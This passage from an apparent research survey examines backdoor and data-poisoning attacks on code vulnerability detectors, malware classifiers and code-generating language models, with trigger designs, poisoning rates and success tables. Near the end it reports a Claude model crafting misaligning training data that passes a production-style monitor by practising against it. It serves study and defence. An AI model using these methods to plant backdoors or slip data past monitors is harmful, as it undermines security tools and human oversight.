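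The attack needs no wrong labels, so an outsider could attempt something similar against a vulnerability detector by publishing safe code that a dataset builder might collect and label correctly.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 149,534 Android apps, including 14,775 malware samples from 400 families. The classifier, a small neural network, used 10,000 features of each app. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 100 apps. The table gives results with the trigger present for five of the ten target families. It counts only malware that a clean model detects, to exclude samples that would have been missed without poisoning.

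| Target family | Samples in family | Target family passed as benign | Other malware passed as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% | 12.3% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% | 66.3% |

Across all ten families, the averages are 89% for the target and 33% for other malware. The attack is therefore effective but only partly selective. The Cussul trigger would protect most malware, whatever its family.

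Similarity between families seems to explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used a simple statistical model to try to separate each of four families from all other malware. The error was 0.0313 for Cussul and 0.0006 for Mobisec. This fits the theory that effects spill over between similar categories. However, the comparison covers only four families, which they picked because their results were especially good or bad.

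Airpush samples usually have many malicious features, which a small trigger may not outweigh. When Yang and colleagues adjusted the search to favour protecting the target, success on Airpush rose from 74.2% to 90.8%, but the share of other malware that got past the detector also rose, from 12.3% to 42.3%.

Yang and colleagues also made the attacker's task harder, using the Mobisec, Leadbolt and Tencentprotect families. With access to only 10% of the training data, the attacker still hid 95% of Mobisec samples but only 49% of Tencentprotect samples. With 20%, the figure for Tencentprotect rose back to 91%. In another test, the training data included about two thirds of the target family's samples, without the trigger and with correct labels, and the attack still succeeded 88% to nearly 100% of the time. This test most resembles a vulnerability dataset, which would normally contain correctly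 labelled examples of the target type. When they limited the attack to triggers that an attacker could build from working app code, it still hid 79% to 93% of the target family's samples.

The attack could not be detected from overall performance. On apps without the trigger, the poisoned models had F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are correct, between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the clean model. But the F1 score is a weak check for small families. Mobisec makes up 0.3% of the malware, so a model that missed every Mobisec sample even without the trigger, much as Dahme's model did with trucks, would have nearly the same F1 score.

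Yang and colleagues argue that selectivity makes a backdoor harder to detect. Their main evidence comes from MNTD, a method that trains thousands of clean and backdoored models and then learns to tell them apart. MNTD detected an ordinary backdoor with an AUC of 0.960, but scored only 0.518 to 0.545 on the selective one, which is close to guessing. However, the two tests differed in more than selectivity. For the ordinary backdoor, MNTD started with good information about which features the trigger might use, but for the selective one it initially had to cover all 10,000. Narrowing these to the 2,171 features that an attacker could realistically use did not help. MNTD also failed on Cussul, even though that backdoor let two thirds of other malware through. Something other than selectivity probably explains part of the result, perhaps the choice of trigger features or the low poisoning rate.

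A backdoor can be removed even if it has not been detected. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) repair poisoned malware classifiers by fine-tuning them on clean data equal to 1% of the training set. They report cutting attack success from 100% to almost zero and count Jigsaw Puzzle among the attacks their method can handle.

### Hiding a category without a trigger

Jigsaw Puzzle helps only an attacker who can modify the malware. An earlier malware experiment comes closer to hiding a whole category of unmodified inputs. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes how the attack made a logistic regression detector miss over 80% of selected malware, apparently without a trigger. Detection of other malware and of benign software hardly changed. But the attacker had to contaminate 15% of the training data, 150 times the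 rate in Jigsaw Puzzle. The attack might need less contamination against a model more flexible than logistic regression.

Attackers may also be able to get samples mislabeled without access to the dataset. Malware datasets often take their labels from antivirus software, much as vulnerability datasets take theirs from scripts that read security fixes. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) exploits disagreements between antivirus software and the detectors that learn from its labels. However, it targets chosen files (30 malicious and 30 benign in one test) rather than a whole malware family.

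The cleanest design of this kind uses photographs. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, take all the training images of a class that the model has no category for and label them as one of the known classes, without adding a trigger. For instance, a model with no category for cats could learn to classify them as dogs. They trained 90 poisoned models on CIFAR-10, one for every ordered pair of its ten classes, and another 90 on ten classes from a second image collection.

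A yes-or-no detector is in a similar position, because it has no category for SQL injection. If every SQL injection flaw in its training data is labeled "safe", it can learn to treat them as a kind of safe code. Yang, Miller and Kesidis point out that a clean test set will not reveal the problem if it contains no examples of the hidden class. Likewise, a team would miss the poisoning if it tested the detector only on data without SQL injection.

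The analogy is limited because a vulnerable database query closely resembles its patched version, while cats and dogs look different enough that a model can learn the hidden class without confusing it with another.

### Recent attacks on code models

*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest detector experiment from that year, which puts the backdoor in a model's instructions rather than its training data. The paper studies assistants that someone builds by writing instructions for a general language model and then offers to others. Users normally cannot see the instructions, so the builder can hide a backdoor in them. The assistant in this experiment inspects code and answers with a CWE number or "safe". When the code contains a trigger, such as an unusual piece of syntax, it should answer "safe" whatever flaw is present.

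The main test used 47 code samples covering 11 CWE types, including SQL injection. The attack succeeded 92.7% of the time on average across four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With ordinary instructions, the triggers alone produced the attacker's answer in at most 7.5% of cases, so the hidden instructions caused nearly all of the effect. On code without the trigger, the backdoored assistants were more accurate than those with ordinary instructions (57.6% versus 46.3%), so a user choosing by accuracy would pick the backdoored one. The attack was less reliable in other programming languages, where success ranged from 4.8% to 84.2% depending on the model and language.

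The backdoor treats all 11 types alike, so the experiment did not test whether it could hide just one. The experiment also had only about four samples per type, too few to measure this well. A defender with access to the instructions can read them, an option that a poisoned training set does not offer.

Attacks on code generators have targeted individual CWE types. *Poison with Style* (2026) targets five types through training data, and *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) targets ten, including SQL injection, through documents that the model looks up while writing code. Both try to make the model write the flaw. Hiding a whole type from a detector is harder, because the detector has to miss all the ways programmers make the same mistake, while a generator only has to produce one vulnerable pattern.

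Documents that an AI system retrieves can also affect how it assesses a vulnerability. In *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), false reference texts led a security agent to dismiss a real vulnerability as impossible to exploit under practical constraints. The false texts did not alter the agent's training, so removing them would remove the cause. A detector trained on wrong labels, however, keeps the error until someone retrains or repairs it, even if the dataset is corrected.

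## Experiments that plant a hidden trigger in a detector

Researchers have tested backdoors on vulnerability detectors more often than any other attack. The experiments below treat all vulnerable code as one class, and none reports an attempt to hide a single weakness type such as SQL injection.

### How researchers plant and test a backdoor

In the usual experiment, a researcher takes a small share of the vulnerable functions in a training set, adds a harmless pattern to each, and changes their labels to "safe". The researcher leaves the other functions unchanged and trains the model normally. To test the trigger, the researcher adds the same pattern to vulnerable functions the model has never seen and counts how many it now classifies as safe.

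The model learns the pattern because an odd statement that always comes with the label "safe" is a much easier clue than the flaw itself. To recognise a flaw, a model has to work out what the code does with its data, and CodeBERT does this poorly on Devign. Its accuracy is about 63%, while always giving the more common answer would score about 54%, based on the class sizes that Ye and colleagues report.

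Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, gave the definition that later work uses. A backdoor is a pair of functions, t and r. The function t adds the trigger to an input, and r turns the correct answer into the one that the attacker wants. For a model F, the success rate is

P[F(t(x)) = r(y)]

where x is an ordinary example and y its correct answer. In an attack on a detector, r returns "safe" whatever y is, and experimenters normally test only vulnerable functions. The formula has no term for what the model would have answered without any poisoning, so the result still needs a baseline.

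There is direct evidence that poisoned models rely on the trigger. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) poisoned CodeBERT with three kinds of inserted statement, then tested 109 functions for each kind. Masking the inserted statement moved the model's output 13 to 52 times as far as masking an equally long piece of other code. In a model trained on clean data, masking the same statement moved the output a fifteenth to a twenty-fifth as far as in the poisoned model.

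### Four kinds of trigger

A useful trigger must meet three conditions. Code containing it must still compile, or a basic check would reject it. The code must also behave as it did without the trigger, because the attacker needs the flaw to keep working. Finally, the pattern must be rare, or other people's code would set off the backdoor by accident.

**Dead code** is the most common trigger. The attacker inserts a statement that never runs or has no effect, such as an instruction behind a condition that is never true. Compilers remove dead code only when they can prove that it is dead. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi point out that a leading C compiler, even at its highest optimisation level, cannot prove that a sine is never below −2. They tested both a fixed statement and statements that varied from sample to sample, which a simple text search would miss. The varied statements worked almost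 as well as the fixed one.

**Renamed identifiers** are functions or variables given unusual names. **Rewritten constants** are numbers replaced with calculations that give the same result. In Lee and colleagues' tests, renaming made the strongest trigger, and rewriting constants, which changes the code very little, made the weakest.

**Unusual style** triggers replace common code with a rare equivalent, such as an old-fashioned form of loop. They add nothing to the program, so a reviewer can't find them by looking for pointless statements.

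Rarity helps a trigger because, according to the theory of poisoning, clean examples that contain the pattern counteract the wrong labels. Ye and colleagues tested this with two naming styles on Devign. Average success fell below 50% once 60% of the clean functions contained the trigger. But a rare pattern can still make a poor trigger. When they poisoned 1% of the training data, one way of writing an increment reached 25% success, although it appears in just 0.4% of the C code they sampled. Names that begin with an underscore appear in 1.5% of the code and reached 97%.

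The model also has to learn the pattern. Ye and colleagues measured how quickly a model's errors on the poisoned examples shrank early in training. Across 15 triggers on Devign, this measure correlated with final success at r = 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

### From method names to vulnerability detectors

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi planted backdoors in models that predict a function's name from its body, rather than in a detector. This was a standard task for code models at the time. They showed that backdoors were easy to install and mentioned malware detection as an application where a backdoor could do serious harm.

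Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, extended the method to vulnerability detection with a set of attacks called CodePoisoner. They poisoned 2% of Devign's training set, or about 437 functions, to attack CodeBERT and TextCNN, a smaller neural network that they trained from scratch.

| Trigger | Success on TextCNN | Success on CodeBERT |
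|---|---|---|
| Renamed identifier | 100% | 99.8% |
| Dead code | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Rewritten constant | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| Snippet written by a language model | 89.4% | 98.3% |

The paper's headline success rate of 98.3% is an average across vulnerability detection, duplicate code recognition and bug repair. For vulnerability detection alone, the eight results above average 96.9%. Accuracy on clean code changed by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

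For the last trigger in the table, a language model wrote a snippet to fit each function, so that no two poisoned samples looked alike. The snippet can change what the function does, which Li and colleagues accept because nobody runs training samples. But the code an attacker later submits for inspection has to run, so this trigger may be less practical than its success rate suggests.

Li and colleagues counted success only among functions that the poisoned model had flagged before they added the trigger. This sensibly leaves out vulnerable functions that the model misses anyway, but it includes false alarms, and an attacker gains nothing when the detector stops flagging a safe function. They also list a success rate of 0% for unpoisoned models, which looks like an assumption, because inserting code can change an unpoisoned model's answer too. With success rates near 100%, neither problem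 changes the conclusion that these backdoors work at a poisoning rate of 2%.

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) then introduced AFRAIDOOR, an attack designed to make triggers harder to find. It renames the variables differently in each function, choosing names that push a small stand-in model toward the attacker's answer, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's model. With 5% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded almost every time against three pre-trained models that summarised Python functions or guessed their names. The experiment did not cover vulnerability detection, but Ye and colleagues later ran AFRAIDOOR against CodeBERT on Devign, where its success rate was 88.4% with 1% of the data poisoned and 100% with 5%.

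*Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (2023) describes an attack at an earlier stage, which plants the backdoor in a general code model before anyone fine-tunes it. Models built on it for various tasks then inherit the backdoor. Unusually, the backdoor affects classification only through the part of the model's internal representation that stands for the end of the input, so a team whose classifier happens to use a different part never activates it.

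Nearly all this work tests detectors on C code. *Software Vulnerability Detection under Poisoning Attacks using CNN-based Image Processing* (2024) is an exception. It tested IVul, a detector that converts code into images and classifies them with an image-processing network, on more than 3,000 samples of C# and PHP. IVul reached 82% to 99% accuracy in an evaluation that included backdoor attacks, and PHP was generally more resilient than C#. PHP is used for web applications, where SQL injection is a common problem, so this experiment is more relevant to SQL injection than tests on Devign are. But accuracy covers both safe and vulnerable samples, so it does not show how many vulnerable samples with a trigger IVul missed and cannot be compared with the success rates above.

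Triggers can also be used to measure how much detectors respond to features unrelated to what the code does. In *Exploring semantic redundancy using backdoor triggers*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with naming conventions, always-true conditions and a compact form of if-statement, using eight vulnerability datasets containing 1.6 million samples. They conclude that this sensitivity limits how far anyone can trust such detectors, and it can cause trouble even without an attacker.

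### Triggers made of ordinary style

Ye and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of style triggers. They listed 25 ways of writing C, C++ and Java, measured how common each is in a large public code collection, and chose triggers from the rare ones. The table shows how often each kind of trigger succeeded against CodeBERT on Devign.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
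| Dead code | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Short fragment added to names | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 88.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Unusual style | 70.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |

Style triggers succeed more than 90% of the time in many of the paper's tests, but they need more poisoned training data to do so on a vulnerability detector. With 10% of the training set poisoned (about 2,180 functions), they also reached 95.5% on CodeT5 (220 million parameters) and 96.5% on a version of StarCoder with 3 billion parameters. That StarCoder model is 24 times as large as CodeBERT but was no more resistant. In every case, accuracy on clean code stayed within one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's.

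Style triggers succeed less often, but people are more likely to overlook them. Twenty participants with a computer science background, split into two groups of ten, looked for poisoned samples, and a majority vote decided each group's answer. The groups found 92% and 100% of the samples with dead-code triggers but only 42% and 50% of those with style triggers. Automatic filters also caught fewer of the samples with style triggers. How many samples people find depends heavily on how researchers run the test. Ye and colleagues' groups found 58% and 75% of AFRAIDOOR's samples, whereas the three participants in AFRAIDOOR's original study found about 4%.

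Success rates vary more than a single table shows. Ye and colleagues used one rare form of loop as a trigger in four experiments with CodeBERT, Devign and a 1% poisoning rate, and its success rates were 58.6%, 74.8%, 77.4% and 86.3%. Many of the percentages match fractions of only about 80 to 120 test functions, so chance explains some of the spread, but probably not all 28 points. Differences between training runs may explain the rest.

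It is also unclear which functions these rates cover. Ye and colleagues list the success rate of some unpoisoned models as 0%. That cannot be right if they tested all vulnerable functions, because a detector with 61% accuracy must miss some of them. In one experiment, weak triggers succeeded only 6% to 11% of the time, far below the share of vulnerable code that CodeBERT normally misses on Devign. Most likely, this experiment, like CodePoisoner's, left out functions that the detector missed without the trigger.

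### Subtracting what the detector misses anyway

Lee and colleagues report a 70.7% success rate for one of their attacks, almost the same as the 70.5% for style triggers. The two rates probably measure different things, and Lee and colleagues give the information needed to interpret theirs.

Lee and colleagues tested how few poisoned functions an attacker needs. They poisoned 0.1%, 0.3% or 0.5% of Devign's 21,854 training functions (21, 65 or 109 functions). With so few, it may matter which functions the attacker picks. Earlier attacks on code models mostly picked at random. Lee and colleagues instead trained their own model and looked for functions where the trigger, more than the surrounding code, changed the model's confidence in the "safe" label.

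The 70.7% figure comes from the smallest attack, which targeted CodeBERT and used a condition that is never true as its trigger. From that figure alone, a reader might conclude that an attacker can hide about seven in ten flaws by altering 21 functions.

But Lee and colleagues also trained CodeBERT on clean data and tested it on the same vulnerable functions, with the trigger included. It classified 56.7% of them as safe, even though it had no backdoor.

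Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 vulnerable functions, all containing the trigger. The clean model misses 567 of them and the poisoned model misses 707, an increase of 14.0 percentage points. When Lee and colleagues picked the 21 functions at random, the increase was only 3.9 points, which would mean 606 missed functions.

The gain still understates the effect in one respect, because a backdoor can hide only flaws that the detector would otherwise catch. If s is the success rate and m is the clean model's miss rate on the same code, the share of catchable flaws that the backdoor hides is

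(s − m) / (1 − m)

In the example, this is 140 out of 433, or 32%, compared with 9% for random picks. These are net figures, because a poisoned model may also catch a few flaws that the clean one missed.

The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for all five triggers at the 0.1% poisoning rate. The last column applies the formula to their selected samples.

| Trigger | Missed by clean model | Success, random samples | Success, selected samples | Catchable flaws hidden |
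|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-true condition | 56.7% | 60.6% | 70.7% | 32% |
| Varied dead code | 55.8% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 41% |
| Always-true assertion | 50.8% | 57.4% | 61.1% | 21% |
| Renamed function | 63.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% | 80% |
| Rewritten constant | 58.1% | 53.8% | 61.3% | 8% |

The correction changes the results most for rewritten constants. With random samples, the poisoned model missed slightly fewer vulnerabilities than the clean one, so there is no sign of a backdoor. Without the correction, this result could have been reported as an attack that works 54% of the time.

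The attack that uses renamed functions remains a threat after the correction. Twenty-one poisoned samples made the detector miss about 80% of the flaws it would otherwise have caught, and randomly chosen samples worked nearly as well.

The clean model's miss rate has to be measured on code that contains the trigger. In the table, that rate ranges from 50.8% to 63.4% depending on the trigger, which suggests that the added code alone changes some of the detector's answers. Measuring it on unmodified functions instead would overstate or understate the backdoor's effect.

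The correction matters less at higher poisoning rates. At 0.5%, the never-true condition with selected samples succeeded 97.3% of the time, hiding 94% of the flaws the detector would otherwise have caught. Rewritten constants succeeded 87.2% of the time, or 69% after correction. Throughout these experiments, average accuracy on clean code stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the unpoisoned model's 63.1%.

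Results at the smallest rate are noisy. Lee and colleagues repeated each test three times, or five for random samples. For the never-true condition, the standard deviation was 5 points with selected samples and 7 with random ones. The 3.9-point gain from random samples is therefore well within the noise, while the 14-point gain is probably real. The 10-point advantage of selecting samples is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is suggestive for so few runs. Selected samples also beat random ones on the other four triggers, which strengthens the case. At 0.3%, however, random samples did better with the always-true assertion, 84.3% to 71.9%. Lee and colleagues warn against relying on any single result at the lowest rates.

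An attacker can select samples without detailed knowledge of the victim model. When Lee and colleagues used CodeT5 to pick samples for an attack on CodeBERT, success at the 0.3% rate fell by no more than 3 points. An attacker with a quarter of the training data did no worse than one with all of it, and did better with rewritten constants, which Lee and colleagues could not explain. CodeT5 seemed more vulnerable than CodeBERT as a victim. Attacks using random samples with rewritten constants succeeded 89% of the time on CodeT5, compared with 60% on CodeBERT. But the results don't include a miss rate for a clean CodeT5, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the backdoor.

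An outsider would need to supply only twenty-one functions, but each one also needs a false label. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could circulate a poisoned copy of a well-known benchmark, which would contain both the code and the false labels.

### Would the backdoor work for only one weakness type?

In the standard design, every poisoned function gets the trigger and the label "safe", whether its original flaw was a memory error or a missing check. Training therefore doesn't tie the trigger to a particular weakness type, so the backdoor probably hides many types at once. This is a guess, because Devign doesn't label flaws by CWE type and the published success rates are averages over all the flaws in its test set. A rate of 70% could mean 70% for every type, or nearly 100% for some and very little for others.

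A general backdoor is enough for an attacker who only wants to get their own SQL injection flaw past a detector, because they can put the trigger in just that code. Hiding other people's flaws would take a subpopulation attack, which none of the experiments in this section tested.

Limiting a backdoor to one weakness type could still help an attacker, because a defender who found the trigger in other code would see no effect. The malware attack Jigsaw Puzzle partly achieved this selectivity. A similar test on a vulnerability detector would have to report the attack's success on the target type separately from its success on other types.

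Each of those figures would also need to be compared with a clean model's miss rate on the same type, because detectors may be much worse at some types than at others, especially types with few training examples. If a clean detector misses 90% of SQL injection flaws and 40% of buffer overflows, and a backdoor raises both figures to 95%, the attack has the same success rate on both types. But it has hidden half of the SQL injection flaws that the clean detector would have caught, and 92% of the buffer overflows.

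## What poisoning studies of large language models add

Most of the detectors in the experiments so far are small models, such as CodeBERT, that a team fine-tunes on one labelled dataset. A detector can instead use a general language model, which a developer first trains on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. A security team may later fine-tune that model on labelled code or simply prompt it. Poison could enter at any training stage. Most of the research on this concerns models that write text or code, and only some of its results apply to a model that labels code as vulnerable or safe.

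### How many poisoned examples it takes

Earlier studies of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

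Souly and colleagues tried to plant a simple behaviour in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaves normally otherwise. They measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

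The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to how teams build detectors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

None of these experiments involved code or a yes-or-no classifier. In the nearest evidence for a classifier, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026, *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*) found that about 32 mislabelled examples planted a backdoor in a language model that flags harmful requests, at every training-set size they tested. A backdoor in a language-model vulnerability detector would therefore probably also need a roughly fixed number of examples. Lee and colleagues' results on Devign fit this, but they used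 only one dataset size, so they could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their percentage.

The finding probably does not extend to hiding a weakness type, such as SQL injection, without a trigger. More clean data adds almost nothing that contradicts a rare trigger, but it does add correctly labelled SQL injection flaws, which contradict the attacker's wrong labels. An attacker needs about 250 wrong labels to outnumber the correct ones for an average CWE type in DiverseVul by two to one. In a dataset ten times as large with the same mix of types, the attacker would need about 2,500. That is the same percentage of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed for a trigger stays roughly constant as the dataset grows.

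Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into the kind of assistant a security team would normally start from. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They also left more complex behaviours for future work. A model can write gibberish after a phrase without understanding the rest of the input, but it has to recognise SQL injection to let only that weakness through. If a team only prompts a model to detect vulnerabilities, pretraining is the most obvious place for an outsider to plant a backdoor, but these results don't establish that an attacker could change how the model judges code this way.

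### Choosing the weakness type in a code generator

Poisoning studies of code generators have given attackers more control over the type of weakness. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how these attacks developed. The first attacks put openly insecure code into training files, where static analysers could find it. These tools check code against rules without running it. Later attacks moved the insecure code into comments, which analysers generally skip. Yan and colleagues then introduced CodeBreaker, which used GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code until analysers and language models no longer detected it. They wanted both the poisoned training files and the code that the model later wrote to pass inspection.

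CodeBreaker gets past vulnerability detectors by evasion, so it isn't evidence that an attacker can poison one. It was designed to defeat a filter that removes vulnerable-looking files from a code generator's training data. That filter would make little sense for a detector, because a detector's training data must include vulnerable examples and the sign of poisoning there is a wrong label.

*Poison with Style* gives detailed results for individual weakness types. In its scenario, the attacker fine-tunes an open model, then publishes it as a secure coding assistant. This is a strong position because the attacker controls the entire fine-tuning set. The trigger is a code style, the layout that an automatic formatter gives to a developer's files. Developers who already use that formatter activate the backdoor without knowing it, so the attacker does not need to change their prompts.

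The researchers poisoned five copies of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder, each for a different CWE type. They had each copy complete functions in real Python scripts related to its CWE type and counted the vulnerable completions with CodeQL, a static analyser.

| Weakness type | Original model, with trigger | Poisoned model, with trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
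| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.4% |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0.3% | 95.2% | 9.5% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% |

The original model rarely wrote these flaws even in the trigger style, so the poisoning caused nearly all of the effect. On separate model-generated test scripts for CWE-20, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code 94.9% of the time, with or without an instruction to avoid the weakness.

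SQL injection was the least successful of the five types. *Poison with Style* suggests that the model's safety training is the reason, but the same model wrote cross-site scripting flaws in 95% of cases. The amount of training data may be a better explanation. SQL injection had the fewest examples (13,638) and cross-site scripting the most (32,706), and the other three types fell between them in roughly the same order as their success rates. Five types are too few to be sure, and some flaws may fit more scripts than others. On randomly chosen scripts, the model poisoned for SQL injection wrote a vulnerable completion 1% of the time, while the one poisoned for cross-site scripting did so 83.2% of the time.

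This is good evidence that an attacker can choose which weakness a generator writes, but weaker evidence that the attacker can leave everything else unchanged. The main results don't show how often the model poisoned for CWE-20 wrote the other four flaws, and CWE-20 is a broad class, which the researchers count as covering nine narrower types. General coding ability also fell. The original model solved 85.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, while the model poisoned for CWE-20 solved 80.0% and the one poisoned for SQL injection solved 73.8%. The researchers also used CodeQL both to sort the training examples and to grade the results, so the rates cover only flaws that CodeQL can detect.

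### Why writing a flaw differs from missing one

A poisoned generator's output contains the weakness. If every poisoned example ends in an SQL injection flaw, the model learns to write SQL injection flaws when the trigger appears. It doesn't need to distinguish them from buffer overflows, because no example teaches it to respond to the trigger with a buffer overflow.

A detector receives the weakness as input, and its wrong answer is "safe" whatever the weakness is. To hide only SQL injection behind a trigger, the model has to learn two rules together:

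- trigger and SQL injection → "safe"
- trigger and any other flaw → "vulnerable"

A model trained only on examples of the first rule can instead learn a simpler one, that the trigger always means "safe". It would then have a general backdoor, even if the attacker poisoned only SQL injection examples.

Another tool or a reviewer can still find a flaw that a generator writes into code. But when a detector misses a flaw, it gives no warning, so a team that relies on it has no particular reason to look at that function again.

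*Poison with Style* did not test whether its poisoned models could find vulnerabilities. A model that writes SQL injection flaws in one code style might still recognise them in someone else's code, or it might have learned to treat them as normal in that style. Testing this would take fairly little work, since the poisoned models already exist, and the results would be useful to companies that use one model both to write code and to review it.

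### Blind spots that fine-tuning creates without an attacker

A security model can develop a narrow blind spot without being poisoned. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared two models descended from the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Meta's general assistant, while Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct had further training on cybersecurity text. Both classified scripts in PowerShell, a Microsoft scripting language, as malicious or benign. This is malware classification, and the experiment used no poisoned data or CWE types.

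On 74 matched pairs of ordinary scripts, the security model was 100% accurate, compared with 95.3% for Llama. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the security model had classified correctly, without changing what they did. For example, he replaced a command with its standard short name or changed its capitalisation, which PowerShell ignores. Of the 153 rewritten scripts, the security model missed 19 and Llama missed none.

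The misses clustered in a few kinds of rewriting. The security model missed all four scripts in which the short name replaced a common download command, but none of the 42 scripts that used most of the more elaborate disguises. The groups are very small, and four misses out of four are compatible with a true miss rate as low as about 40%. Fetterman treats these groups as targets for further testing rather than as estimates of how often such evasion works.

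Inside the security model, the parts that normally carry evidence of malice still responded to the rewritten scripts, but later processing reversed the effect of that evidence. Fetterman attributes this to the extra training, which tied the verdict too closely to the usual spelling of certain commands. To check for this without writing disguised scripts, Fetterman blanked out the command names in ordinary malicious scripts and measured the change in each model's confidence. Blanking out the download command made Llama less confident that the script was malicious, as one would expect, but made the security model more confident.

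That test correctly identified the download command as a weak point, but only 4 of the 19 misses involved it. Changing the instructions did not reliably fix the problem either. When Fetterman told the security model to judge a script by its overall purpose, the model caught the scripts with the short command name, but it missed 12 of the 43 scripts in one set with altered capitalisation, up from 5.

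The comparison does not isolate one cause, because each model had its own instruction training after the two diverged, and any of the later stages might have introduced the weakness. It also covers only one pair of models. Even so, it complicates the search for backdoors. Running suspicious code through an unpoisoned model can help distinguish a backdoor from ordinary evasion, but Llama would be the wrong model to use here. It caught every rewritten script that the security model missed, and a backdoor in the security model would produce the same pattern. A fair comparison needs a model that had the same additional training, but on clean data.

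### Poison that passes inspection

Training data can also pass an automatic screen and still do harm. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to produce training data that causes misalignment, meaning broadly undesirable behaviour, in a small research model. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded when given enough attempts, mostly by placing the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

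The test deliberately favoured the attacker. A real attacker might have no access to the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. Fiction also has no obvious counterpart in a set of labelled functions. But the advantage of practising against a screen does carry over. If a screen catches 90% of wrong labels on SQL injection flaws, an attacker who can query it could prepare 1,000 mislabelled functions and submit only the 100 that pass. The screen would catch none of the submitted functions, so its 90% catch rate would be no guide to its performance on the attacker's data.

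A detector's training data may be even harder to screen than ordinary text. A mislabelled function is real code marked "safe", with no offensive content or unusual request to flag. Finding the error requires judging whether the code is vulnerable, which is the task the detector is meant to learn. A much stronger model could check the labels for a smaller one, but a team training its best available detector has no stronger model to use.

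In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show that a dataset can be harmful even when testing the poisoned part alone reveals nothing. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 examples that contained a trigger and came from a model told to answer in German. None of the examples contained German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean, trigger-free examples of the same task to the training data, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

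Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task with the trigger, so the model cannot tell which of them is responsible for the behaviour. It mostly attributes the behaviour to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

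L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly fine-tuning tends to keep the model close to its original behaviour. If a = 50 and c = 1,500, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants to suit their illustration, so the good fit with the experiment does not test the theory. The formula also doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without any clean data.

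This is consistent with the earlier finding that clean examples weaken a backdoor, because the clean functions that Ye and colleagues used contained the trigger, whereas Clarke and colleagues' clean examples did not.

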